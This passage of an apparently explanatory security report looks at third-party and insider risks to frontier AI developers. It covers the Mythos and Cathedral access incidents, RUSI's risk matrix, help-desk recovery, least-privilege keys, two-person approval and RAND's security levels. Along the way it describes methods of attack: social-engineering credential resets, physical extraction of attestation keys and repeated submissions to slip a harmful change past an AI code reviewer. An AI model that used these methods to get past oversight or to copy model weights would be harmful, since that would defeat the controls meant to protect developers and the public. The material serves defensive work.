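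The agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and salary and job offer details. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not reach source code or model weights, and employees' conversations with Claude apparently stayed private.

The companies describe the breach differently. Cathedral's report presents it as a warning to every American company, because flaws in ordinary business software were enough to get into such an advanced organisation. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral gains from a dramatic result because it sells this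 kind of work, and Anthropic had reason to prefer a milder one because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The Mythos group used a restricted model but, as far as anyone has reported, learned little about Anthropic's staff. Cathedral did not reach the models' weights, but it learned a good deal about the staff, including salaries and private messages, which could help a criminal reach the models by choosing whom to bribe or impersonate. Checking which models each contractor may use would not have stopped Cathedral, and patching the business software would not have stopped the Mythos group.

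### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to map what can go wrong with each kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. These involved 39 experts in all, from AI developers, evaluation companies, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models, whose weights are not public, and leaves out government regulators.

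The paper covers eight kinds of harm. Someone might steal the model by copying its weights or by training another model on its answers. They might learn enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one, or tamper with it. They might bypass its safety controls (a jailbreak) or use it to cause harm in the world, which the paper calls weaponisation. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

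A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. A dash marks unrated combinations.

| Kind of access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
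| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| System prompt and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
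| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, informed by published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect others to revise them. Some entries look doubtful. For example, the matrix has no rating for stolen credentials under "Connected tools and environment", even though that category includes API keys and an earlier table in the paper lists the risk for that kind of access.

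The paper proposes technical, procedural and contractual measures for most of the risks. For lingering access, for example, these are credentials that expire automatically, an end-of-project checklist and a contract with an end date. Developers are responsible for all the technical measures and share most of the others with evaluators. The list has no separate entry for tampering, even though the paper describes the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access.

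### The matrix applied to Mythos

The workshops ended about four months before the Mythos case, so the case is a fair test of the matrix. The group could send prompts and read answers, which Hurel and colleagues place among the least risky kinds of access overall. That underrates the danger for Mythos, because Anthropic restricted the model over what it could do for anyone who sent it prompts, so an attacker had no need to steal the weights. The matrix's ratings don't account for how capable the model is. A developer that uses the matrix should probably raise the weaponisation rating for prompts when the model can write working attacks.

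The paper was right that minor information can lead to something worse. The format of a model's address is hardly worth keeping secret, but it was all that someone who already had an account still needed.

The list of measures also includes limiting an evaluator's access point to the defined task, which would have mattered most here. This measure is meant to stop people from learning how to rebuild a model, but it would also have restricted the contractor to assigned models. The listed measures against stolen credentials, such as hardware security keys, would have helped little if the contractor was a willing member of the group.

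### What tighter limits cost outside evaluators

Giving outsiders less access, the simplest response to these cases, would leave developers largely judging their own models. An evaluator who can only send prompts sees a limited number of answers and has to guess which questions will reveal problems. Hurel and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that such evaluators may also misjudge why a model behaved as it did. Evaluators who can examine a model's weights, internal activity and training records can probably assess its risks more accurately.

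Developers benefit from this scrutiny too. Anthropic says that testing by American and British government bodies "materially improved the security of our systems". But a developer that simply prefers not to be examined can cite security as its reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the concern is real. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give evaluators "sufficient access", including to unfiltered versions of models where appropriate, but it doesn't define how much is sufficient, which leaves room for such refusals.

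The group in the Mythos case had the shallowest kind of access, and the problem was that one account could reach too many models. The case is therefore a weak argument for shallower access. Anthropic could limit each evaluator to their assigned models and still let them study those models in depth.

Deep access is also risky, especially when evaluators receive a copy of the weights. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not take the weights back, whereas Anthropic could shut off the contractors' key in 90 minutes. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators examine weights inside protected hardware that prevents any export.

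That would protect the weights, but a developer that runs the hardware may be able to watch the tests and later train its models to pass them. An independent operator could reduce this problem, but would add one more supplier with access to the weights.

In response to the test-environment incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, temporarily losing some independent scrutiny. It had resumed the evaluations by 31 August under new conditions. By default, evaluators must now disconnect the test environment from the internet, keep API keys outside it and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic still gives evaluators models with reduced safeguards, so they can measure the same dangerous abilities as before.

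## Checking who is asking

Anthropic can restrict an evaluator's account to certain models, but the restriction only helps if the evaluator is the one using the account. A company has to check this at sign-in and whenever somebody asks to replace lost credentials. Passkeys have made the sign-in check much stronger, but the replacement check often still depends on a phone call.

### How a passkey ties a sign-in to the real site

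When the insurer's engineer registers a passkey, her phone or security key creates a linked pair of keys. It gives the public key to the sign-in service and keeps the private key, filed under the service's web address. At each sign-in, the service sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the open page. The device finds the private key for that address, prompts the engineer for a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and signs both the challenge and the address. The service checks the signature with the public key.

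On a relay page, the browser reports the fake address. The attacker can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it along, but the engineer's device has no key for the fake address, so it signs nothing. If a faulty device signed anyway, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. The attacker gets no usable signature even if the engineer believes the caller.

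The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". NIST therefore doesn't count any code that a user types by hand as phishing-resistant. It rates the smart cards that many US government staff carry above passkeys, because the cards sign details of the encrypted connection itself. This protects users even if an attacker has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's address.

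### How well it works in practice

Okta found that the phishing kit behind the Inception campaign of autumn 2026 could not get past phishing-resistant authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* reaches the same conclusion about earlier kits, provided the employer requires passkeys or Okta's FastPass. Okta has an interest in the result because it sells FastPass, but the result is expected from how these methods are designed. Some callers also now ask employees to register a passkey, which suggests that the callers cannot relay one.

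Google began requiring security keys in early 2017, and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. There was no comparison group, though a company of that size must have received many attempts. A 2022 attack on Cloudflare provides stronger evidence. The attackers texted at least 76 employees a link to a fake Okta page, and three entered their passwords. The attackers still could not sign in, because Cloudflare required security keys. Twilio, a communications company that faced a very similar attack at about the same time, lost customer data.

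Okta's *Why basic MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing* (2026) reports that adoption of phishing-resistant methods rose 63% from 2024. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks these methods stopped, and if few people used them in 2024, most users may still rely on something weaker.

### Ways around a passkey

If the engineer's account also accepts a code sent by text message, the attacker will ask for the code. Offering passkeys therefore adds little protection until the company turns off the weaker methods, or at least refuses them for important applications.

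Registration is another weak point. The callers Bordjiba described added their own passkeys to victims' accounts, and NIST's rules would not necessarily prevent this. NIST sorts sign-ins into three levels, and a password with a phone code reaches the middle one, as do many passkeys. To add a new sign-in method, a user must sign in at the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which she will use the new method, whichever is lower. An attacker who has relayed a password and code can meet that condition. The owner would get a notice, but a caller might be on the phone with her at the time, explaining it away. Diallo recommends a stricter rule that takes into account the network, whether the company manages the device, and which methods the user already has.

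A passkey also doesn't protect a session that has already begun. Scattered Spider, the group that some outlets link to the Clorox calls, has used malware to copy session tokens from infected computers, according to *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that they and their foreign partners updated in July 2025. NIST mentions an emerging remedy that requires the browser to prove it holds a key stored on the original computer. A copied token would then fail on other computers, though malware could still act from the infected one.

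Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, so the private key can leave the phone. NIST requires keys that cannot be exported for its highest assurance level, and a company should probably want the same for anyone who can copy model weights. NIST concedes that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" about employees who willingly help an attacker.

That leaves the help desk, which can remove the strongest passkey on request.

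### A recovery procedure that an impostor can know in advance

According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider callers first find out what steps a help desk requires for a reset. They then call employees and the help desk to collect the information those steps require, and only afterwards ask for the reset. A sound procedure therefore has to work against a caller who already knows its steps.

Suppose a caller gives the engineer's name and says she has lost her phone. The insurer could handle the request like this:

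1. The agent asks no personal questions. Dates of birth, staff numbers and managers' names are too easy to look up or buy.
2. The agent hangs up and rings a number recorded when the engineer joined. The lost phone may be in a thief's hands, so the insurer needs a second number on file, and the agent ignores any number that somebody changed in the past month.
3. The engineer confirms the request on a device she already uses, such as her work laptop. If she has lost that too, the agent finds her manager through the staff directory. The manager speaks to her, preferably in person, and approves the request by signing in with the manager's own passkey.
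4. The system sends a notice to every address on file and waits, perhaps for four hours. If the engineer did not ask for the reset, she can cancel it from the notice.
5. The system issues a single-use code that can only register a new passkey on a company-managed device. It also cancels the lost passkey and ends all open sessions.

The callback defeats a faked caller ID, but Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to its own SIM cards, so the agent needs a further confirmation. The manager's approval should not come by email or chat, because the group reads its victims' Slack, Teams and email, and has joined calls in which companies discussed how to get rid of it.

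An impostor is much less likely to succeed if the help desk requires both the callback and the manager's confirmation than if it accepts either. If an impostor has a 4% chance of passing the callback and a 10% chance of fooling the manager, and the two are independent, the chance of passing both is 0.4%, while the chance of passing at least one is 13.6%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an intruder already inside the network may be able to defeat both checks. Companies tend to add recovery options for convenience, and each one that works alone gives an impostor another chance.

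Administrators need stricter rules. At the insurer, this group should include anyone who can edit the system prompt or read stored conversations in bulk, as well as help desk agents, who can reset other people's accounts. The insurer could refuse to reset these accounts by phone and instead require an office visit or the approval of two people, with a longer delay.

The same rules have to cover vendors' staff. A contractor's manager works for another company, so the insurer's agent can't look that manager up in a directory. The insurer can instead collect the contractor's phone numbers at the start of the contract and agree on two named people at the vendor who may confirm a request. If contractors reach the insurer's systems through the vendor's single sign-on, the vendor's help desk has to follow the procedure too, because a careless reset there gives an impostor the same access.

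### What the official guidance requires

The FBI and CISA advisory is much more specific about the attack than about password resets. It recommends passkeys, security keys or certificate-based sign-in, closer monitoring of risky logins and continued staff training. For the help desk, it refers readers to *Incidents impacting retailers*, a blog post by Ellison and Whitehouse, two officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The post advises organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting a password, especially staff with high privileges. The advice is sound, but a company that asks for a username and a manager's name could review its process and decide that it was adequate.

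NIST recognises four methods of account recovery, none of which relies on personal questions: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. For an account at the middle assurance level, the user needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code and a sign-in method that still works, or a repeat of the identity check. Codes sent by text expire after 10 minutes and those sent by email after 24 hours. Services must notify the account owner of every recovery and support at least two addresses for these notices.

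The insurer's procedure is similar. Its callback resembles a code sent to an address on file, and the manager resembles a trusted contact, although a manager who talks to the engineer is harder to fool than a friend who only forwards a code. NIST allows a wait during recovery but doesn't require one. For its most carefully verified accounts, it requires a comparison with a fingerprint, face or similar record taken in person at the start, which is stricter than anything in the insurer's procedure.

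NIST also lets an organisation use another method, such as a conversation with an agent, if it analyses the risk and documents the choice. This is reasonable because NIST can't foresee every workplace, but an organisation could use good documentation to justify a weak phone check.

### Faces, voices and documents

A video call may not confirm who is asking. One did expose the false engineer hired under John Kurrle's name, but that impostor had apparently made no attempt to look like Kurrle. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the colleagues on screen were AI-generated. Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in 2024 and found that participants identified deepfakes correctly about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

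Software may do better, but NIST's standards still allow some deliberate fakes to succeed. NIST requires face recognition for sign-in to confuse two people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, but that rate assumes an impostor who makes no effort. Against deliberate fakes, such as a mask or a photograph held up to the camera, NIST recommends an acceptance rate below 7%. At 7%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed artificial video into the software, so NIST advises checking that the images come from a known sensor. NIST bars voice comparison for sign-in.

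A video check is most useful when it takes place on a company laptop that the impostor doesn't have, though much of the protection then comes from the laptop. A manager who knows the engineer can strengthen the check by asking her about yesterday's work, but an intruder who has read her messages may also know the answer.

Photographs of identity documents have the same weakness. AI tools can produce a convincing licence, and thieves already have real ones, including those of Uber drivers. The chip in a modern passport is better evidence because the issuing government has digitally signed its contents, and no image generator can forge that signature. The chip shows that the passport is genuine, but somebody still has to check that the person holding it is its owner.

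### The cost to people who are really locked out

A strict procedure makes every honest caller wait. If the insurer has 5,000 employees and one in ten gets locked out each year, a four-hour delay wastes up to 2,000 working hours, or about one employee's working year. The insurer can avoid most of that by having everyone register passkeys on two devices. NIST encourages at least two means of signing in for this reason. If four out of five locked-out employees could sign in with their second device, the loss would fall to 400 hours.

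For the rest, the insurer can give limited access during the wait, such as to email and the calendar but not to customer records. It can also make sure no urgent job depends on a single engineer's account.

Identity checks burden some people more than others. A remote contractor can't easily visit an office, and not everyone has a passport or a second phone. NIST's target for face recognition allows a system to reject almost 5% of genuine attempts, and NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. Checks are harder for customers than for employees because customers have no manager to vouch for them. Recovery codes would help, but only if customers saved them.

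### What phishing training achieves

Companies also try to teach employees to recognise deception. The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analyses an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw training material, which was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email. In the control group, those who clicked saw only an error page.

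Trained employees clicked less often, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Which email they received mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The mandatory annual training did no better, since people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had completed it many months earlier.

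One reason is that employees usually didn't read the material through. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up. The exercise may have helped, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid links. Employees who completed several pages of static advice did worse afterwards, but only people who kept clicking had the chance to complete several.

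In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes dismisses such studies as limited and badly run. He works for KnowBe4, which sells training and supplied the hospital's annual course, and he acknowledges his bias. He says customers who send tests at least monthly reduce their click rate from over 30% to under 5%, but the hospital also sent tests roughly monthly. Without a control group, a falling click rate is weak evidence that training works, because the rate also depends on which email is sent. UC San Diego Health could have shown a fall from 31% to 2% without training anybody by sending the holiday email first and the password email last.

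Random assignment makes the hospital's result persuasive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employees often receive training because they clicked on something, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained staff can make useful training look harmful.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covered only one organisation, counted clicks rather than passwords given away, and used a control group that had also taken the annual course. But other studies reached similar conclusions. Rozema and Davis (2025) tested training in a different kind of organisation and found it ineffective, while harder emails raised the click rate from 7% to 15%. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found a small benefit from training. However, employees who only received a warning about the consequences of failing another test improved just as much, so training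 may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

All of these experiments used email. A caller can answer doubts as they arise, so training might help even less against calls. But "hang up and ring the help desk yourself" is a simpler lesson than how to inspect a web address. A trial that uses calls is needed to establish whether training works better or worse against them. Diallo recommends that companies give staff a way to verify anyone who claims to be from the help desk, which would at least give trainers a specific procedure to teach.

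Training may be more useful for getting people to report. Suppose callers ring 20 of the insurer's employees, and each has a 5% chance of giving up a password and a 10% chance of promptly reporting the call. There is about a 64% chance that at least one gives up a password and about an 88% chance that at least one reports, and a single report lets the security team warn everyone else. The hospital experiment did not measure reporting. Rozema and Davis consider reporting promising, though false alarms also take up the security team's time.

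Ho and colleagues advise organisations with limited money to put technical measures first, such as hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Help desk agents are a separate case because the experiments tested ordinary staff, whereas an agent has one narrow procedure to learn. A company can make test calls to its own help desk and its outsourcer's, and count how many end in a reset without the required checks.

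## Limiting what one vendor or one person can do

Even a careful help desk will sometimes let an impostor in, and identity checks don't stop a bribed agent. But a company can limit in advance how much damage any one account could do. The main rule is least privilege, which means each person or program gets only the access its task needs.

### One vendor key, written two ways

Suppose the insurer hires a vendor to grade its claims assistant. Every night, the vendor's program reads some of the day's conversations and uses a model to grade the assistant's answers. The quickest setup is to give the program a key that can read everything the insurer has stored, call every model the insurer pays for, and be used from any computer. The program will then work the first time, without anyone having to determine what access it needs.

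It needs much less. The figures here are illustrative.

| | Wide key | Narrow key |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | All 3 million stored conversations | That day's sample of 2,000, with names and policy numbers removed |
| Models it can call | Every model on the account | One inexpensive model |
| Where it works | Any computer | The vendor's own servers |
| How long it works | Until somebody cancels it | One hour |
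| Spending limit | None | $50 a day |
| Who uses it | Several vendors | This vendor only |

A thief who copies the wide key can download all 3 million conversations, including medical details, and sell access to the insurer's models until someone notices. The thief who supplied Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours. The narrow key works only from the vendor's servers, so a thief would have to control one of them to use it, and would then get only 2,000 conversations and $50 of model use that day.

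A thief who stays on the server can collect a new key and a new sample every night. After 30 days, the thief would have taken 60,000 conversations (2% of what the wide key exposes at once) and $1,500 of model use. The narrow key therefore slows the theft, and its value depends on how soon somebody finds the intruder.

### What each limit stops, and what it costs

A key's scope limits access only if every service checks it. Railway's credential for publishing builds also worked on an internal workflow system, which is how the intruder got further. Narrow scopes also take work to maintain because tasks change. When a nightly job fails because it lacks a permission, the fastest fix is to grant a broader one, and few people later narrow it. Setting an expiry date on every added permission helps, although some jobs will fail again when it expires.

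Access is harder to limit for AI agents, since an agent that handles varied requests may need different files and tools each time. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permission systems for agents third among AI security priorities.

Short-lived credentials help against thieves who store keys and use them later. Heavy use of the two stolen keys that Wiz traced began four and seven days after the theft, so keys that lasted a day or less would already have expired. But the vendor's server must authenticate each time it requests a new key, and a thief who takes over the server can request keys the same way. Every program that depends on the service issuing the keys also stops if that service fails.

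Tying a key to a network location stops a thief who has only a copy of the key. This works best when the vendor has its own addresses. On some hosting platforms, many customers' programs share the same outgoing addresses, so a thief could rent space there and pass the check. Vendors also change addresses, and the grading job will fail if nobody tells the insurer.

If four vendors share a key, the insurer can't tell from its logs which of them leaked it, and cancelling it cuts off all four. Giving each vendor a separate account solves both problems, though the insurer then has more keys to track. Each account should have a named employee at the insurer who knows what it is for, because otherwise nobody will dare to delete it when the contract ends.

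Spending caps limit the bill but can cut off real customers. If a hailstorm triples the number of claims, a tight cap could take the assistant offline when policyholders most need it. An attacker might also exhaust the cap on purpose. The insurer can give the assistant a generous cap and each vendor a separate, small one, so that a thief who uses up the grading vendor's cap stops only the grading. Daily caps are safer than monthly ones because a thief can use up a monthly cap in an afternoon.

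Sending a vendor less data and deleting it sooner reduce what a thief can steal from the vendor. If the insurer keeps conversations for 30 days instead of three years, a thief finds about 97% fewer of them, but the insurer has fewer records to check when a policyholder complains about an answer from last spring. Removing names also helps, though someone who describes a rare illness and a small home town may still be identifiable.

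Temporary administrator access applies the same idea to staff. An engineer who needs powerful rights for four hours a week would hold them 2.4% of the time. An intruder in her account could wait for those hours or request the rights in her name, so the time limit is much more useful when someone else has to approve each request.

Many people who work with a model never need to copy it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted read access, so a developer can put them behind an interface that resists copying. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company's 2024 plans also included research tools that work without direct access to the weights.

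### Two-person approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-person approval for access to model weights. An employee who needs access signs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person must authorise the request at that moment. The permission then expires automatically.

Let *p* be the chance that the first person yields to an attacker, whether through deception, a bribe or a threat. Let *q* be the chance that the second person yields given that the first has. Then

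P(both yield) = *p* × *q*.

Nobody has good measurements of *p* or *q*, but the formula shows why the second person's independence matters so much. Suppose *p* is 1%. If *q* is also 1%, the chance that both yield is 0.01%. If *q* is 10%, the chance is 0.1%. If the second person always goes along with the first, *q* is 100% and the chance is 1%, the same as if only the first person had to yield.

Two colleagues with the same manager are not independent, because an attacker who corrupts or impersonates that manager can put pressure on both. Sending both the same deceptive message also raises *q*, because a message that fooled the first person is probably persuasive. The first person may also make it more convincing, since an engineer who honestly believes the security team needs a file will argue for the request more persuasively than one who is lying.

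Routine approval may be the most common problem. Suppose the approver accepts one request in ten without reading it and would wrongly accept 1% of the rest. Then *q* is 10% + 90% × 1%, or 10.9%. Reading the other requests more carefully could lower *q* to 10% at best.

Letting requesters choose their approver also adds risk. If 20 people can approve and each has an independent 1% chance of yielding, a corrupt engineer who can ask them one after another raises *q* from 1% to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, as long as nobody who refuses mentions it. The system should therefore pick the approver, preferably from another team, and report every refusal. It should also show the approver the exact command that will run, because the requester's description may be false.

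If staff make 60 approval requests a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, approvers spend five hours a day on them. Requiring approval for everything also teaches approvers to approve requests without reading them. It is probably better to require approval only for a few actions, such as copying weights, changing a live system prompt or resetting an administrator's account.

Companies also need an emergency route for when no approver is available, but if one person can use it alone, the risk returns to *p*. Anthropic lists reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work it still had to do in 2025.

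Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files. Nobody can bribe or threaten a model, but an insider who can submit many versions of a harmful change may eventually find one that the model accepts. A human colleague would probably wonder about the earlier attempts.

### Hiding data and weights from the host's staff

Approval rules inside the insurer or the AI developer don't bind the cloud host's employees. Encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and the machine's administrators can then read it from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps a customer's memory encrypted, with keys that stay inside the processor. The host's administrators can still switch the program off, but they see only encrypted data when they read its memory.

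The customer also needs evidence that the distant machine really has this protection switched on and is running the right program. Remote attestation provides it:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software loaded into the protected memory.
2. It signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
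4. If both are correct, the customer sends the key that decrypts the data or weights.

This arrangement would prevent a bribed administrator from copying the weights by reading the machine's memory. It could also protect conversations at an inference provider, as long as the approved program doesn't write them to an ordinary log.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights, the attestation report will still look correct. An insider at the developer who can add programs to the approved list could add one that copies the weights, so changes to the list need approval from two people. Attestation also doesn't stop someone with a stolen API key from using the model.

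The hardware also has weaknesses. Programs sharing a processor can sometimes infer each other's secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. In 2018 researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's protected memory, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Chip makers can repair some flaws with updates, but customers then have to refuse machines without those updates.

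Physical attacks are the bigger problem when the threat is the host's own staff. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. They recovered attestation keys from up-to-date machines, and anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products defend against. The attack requires physical access, which a data-centre technician may have but a remote administrator does not. The host therefore still needs locked cabinets, cameras and a rule against working on the machines alone.

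Confidential computing also makes ordinary work harder, because engineers can't inspect a failing program's memory as freely and every software update needs a new approved hash. Even so, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware built specifically to hold weights eighth.

Progress in confidential computing, access control and the management of keys that protect model weights may be expensive. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research. They considered these areas highly important but did not expect $10 million over two years to bring significant advances. Only a few people rated some of the areas, so the result is a rough guide.

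### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sorts defences for model weights by the strongest attacker they can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
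| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

SL3 is the first level that includes insider threats. States also recruit insiders, so an engineer who works for an intelligence service is better understood as part of a state operation, which calls for SL4 or SL5. Even SL5, the highest level, may not stop such an operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes defences that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

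RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's researchers looked for real examples of each and asked experts how feasible it would be for each class of attacker. They interviewed 32 people, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The feasibility ratings are therefore informed judgements, and those about insiders may be the least reliable.

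RAND advises developers to immediately reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. Keeping fewer copies of the weights also helps. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some researchers' laptops still held weights, but expected developers to confine them to data centres.

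The levels cover only the theft of weights. They leave out tampering with a model and misuse of legitimate access, so a developer could reach SL5 while a contractor used models they had not been assigned. They also leave out knowledge of the techniques that make models better, for which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five further levels. Someone can pick up these techniques from a screen or pass them on in a brief conversation, so narrow permissions that limit what an engineer can copy do not stop her from sharing what she remembers.

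### What developers say they protect against

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The security measures are meant to protect model weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and untargeted attacks by states. They also cover "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with no access to the systems that process weights.

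Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. ASL-3 is therefore similar to RAND's SL3 in its protection against criminals but weaker against insiders.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025 by changing a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out these standards. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic calls the change a minor revision, but it was a large one for insider risk because, in the same month that the standard took effect, it stopped covering the people best placed to copy the weights.

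Anthropic still restricts the employees covered by the exclusion, but it does not claim that its measures would be enough. These employees can request the weights, but their requests need two-person approval. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A one-terabyte file takes under three hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed.

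The status of the cloud hosts' staff is less clear. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a promise to resist corporate espionage teams has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of those companies' employees can reach machines that run Anthropic's models. Anthropic's promise covers these employees if they count as outsiders, but not if they count as insiders with access to systems that process weights. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access, but the published definition doesn't settle whether the partners' employees are themselves insiders.

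Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 without bringing these insiders into scope. In its risk report that month, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and sets a much higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these industry-wide standards alone.

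There may be little time to put these controls in place. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly automate such research as soon as early 2027. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It aims to have broadly hardened its internal systems by July 2027. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that it might eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, but by May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years.

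Other leading developers describe their aims differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", but doesn't claim that OpenAI has met this goal. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, so the recommendation for the weapons-related models does not include them.

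A developer can also overlook some of the people who have access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic did not consider its human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, although outside vendors' workers had been using them without the biological-weapons filters since May 2025. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low.

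## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

The grading vendor's narrow key limits what a thief gets each night, but the theft continues until someone notices and cancels the key. The theft is hard to notice because a thief with the vendor's credentials does much the same as the vendor's program, which signs in every night, reads customers' conversations and sends them to a model.

### Why Uber's alerts did not fire

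After the breach at Fireworks AI, Uber had to explain to state attorneys general why its own security team had missed the theft of drivers' licences. In a letter to Iowa, which ITPro quotes, Uber's lawyers said that alerts were switched on but none triggered because the intruders used "valid credentials and data flows enabled by the compromise" at the supplier.

Because the intruders had valid credentials, there was no failed sign-in to report. The phrase "data flows" suggests they may also have copied the files along a route Fireworks normally used, in which case even the network address could have looked normal.

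An alert for unusual volume might have detected the theft, since Uber has notified 149,346 people, according to Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026). But the stolen files included text extracted from the licences, so Fireworks' job apparently involved reading many of them. If Fireworks sometimes processed backlogs of that size, the theft would have looked like normal work.

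### Signals worth an alert

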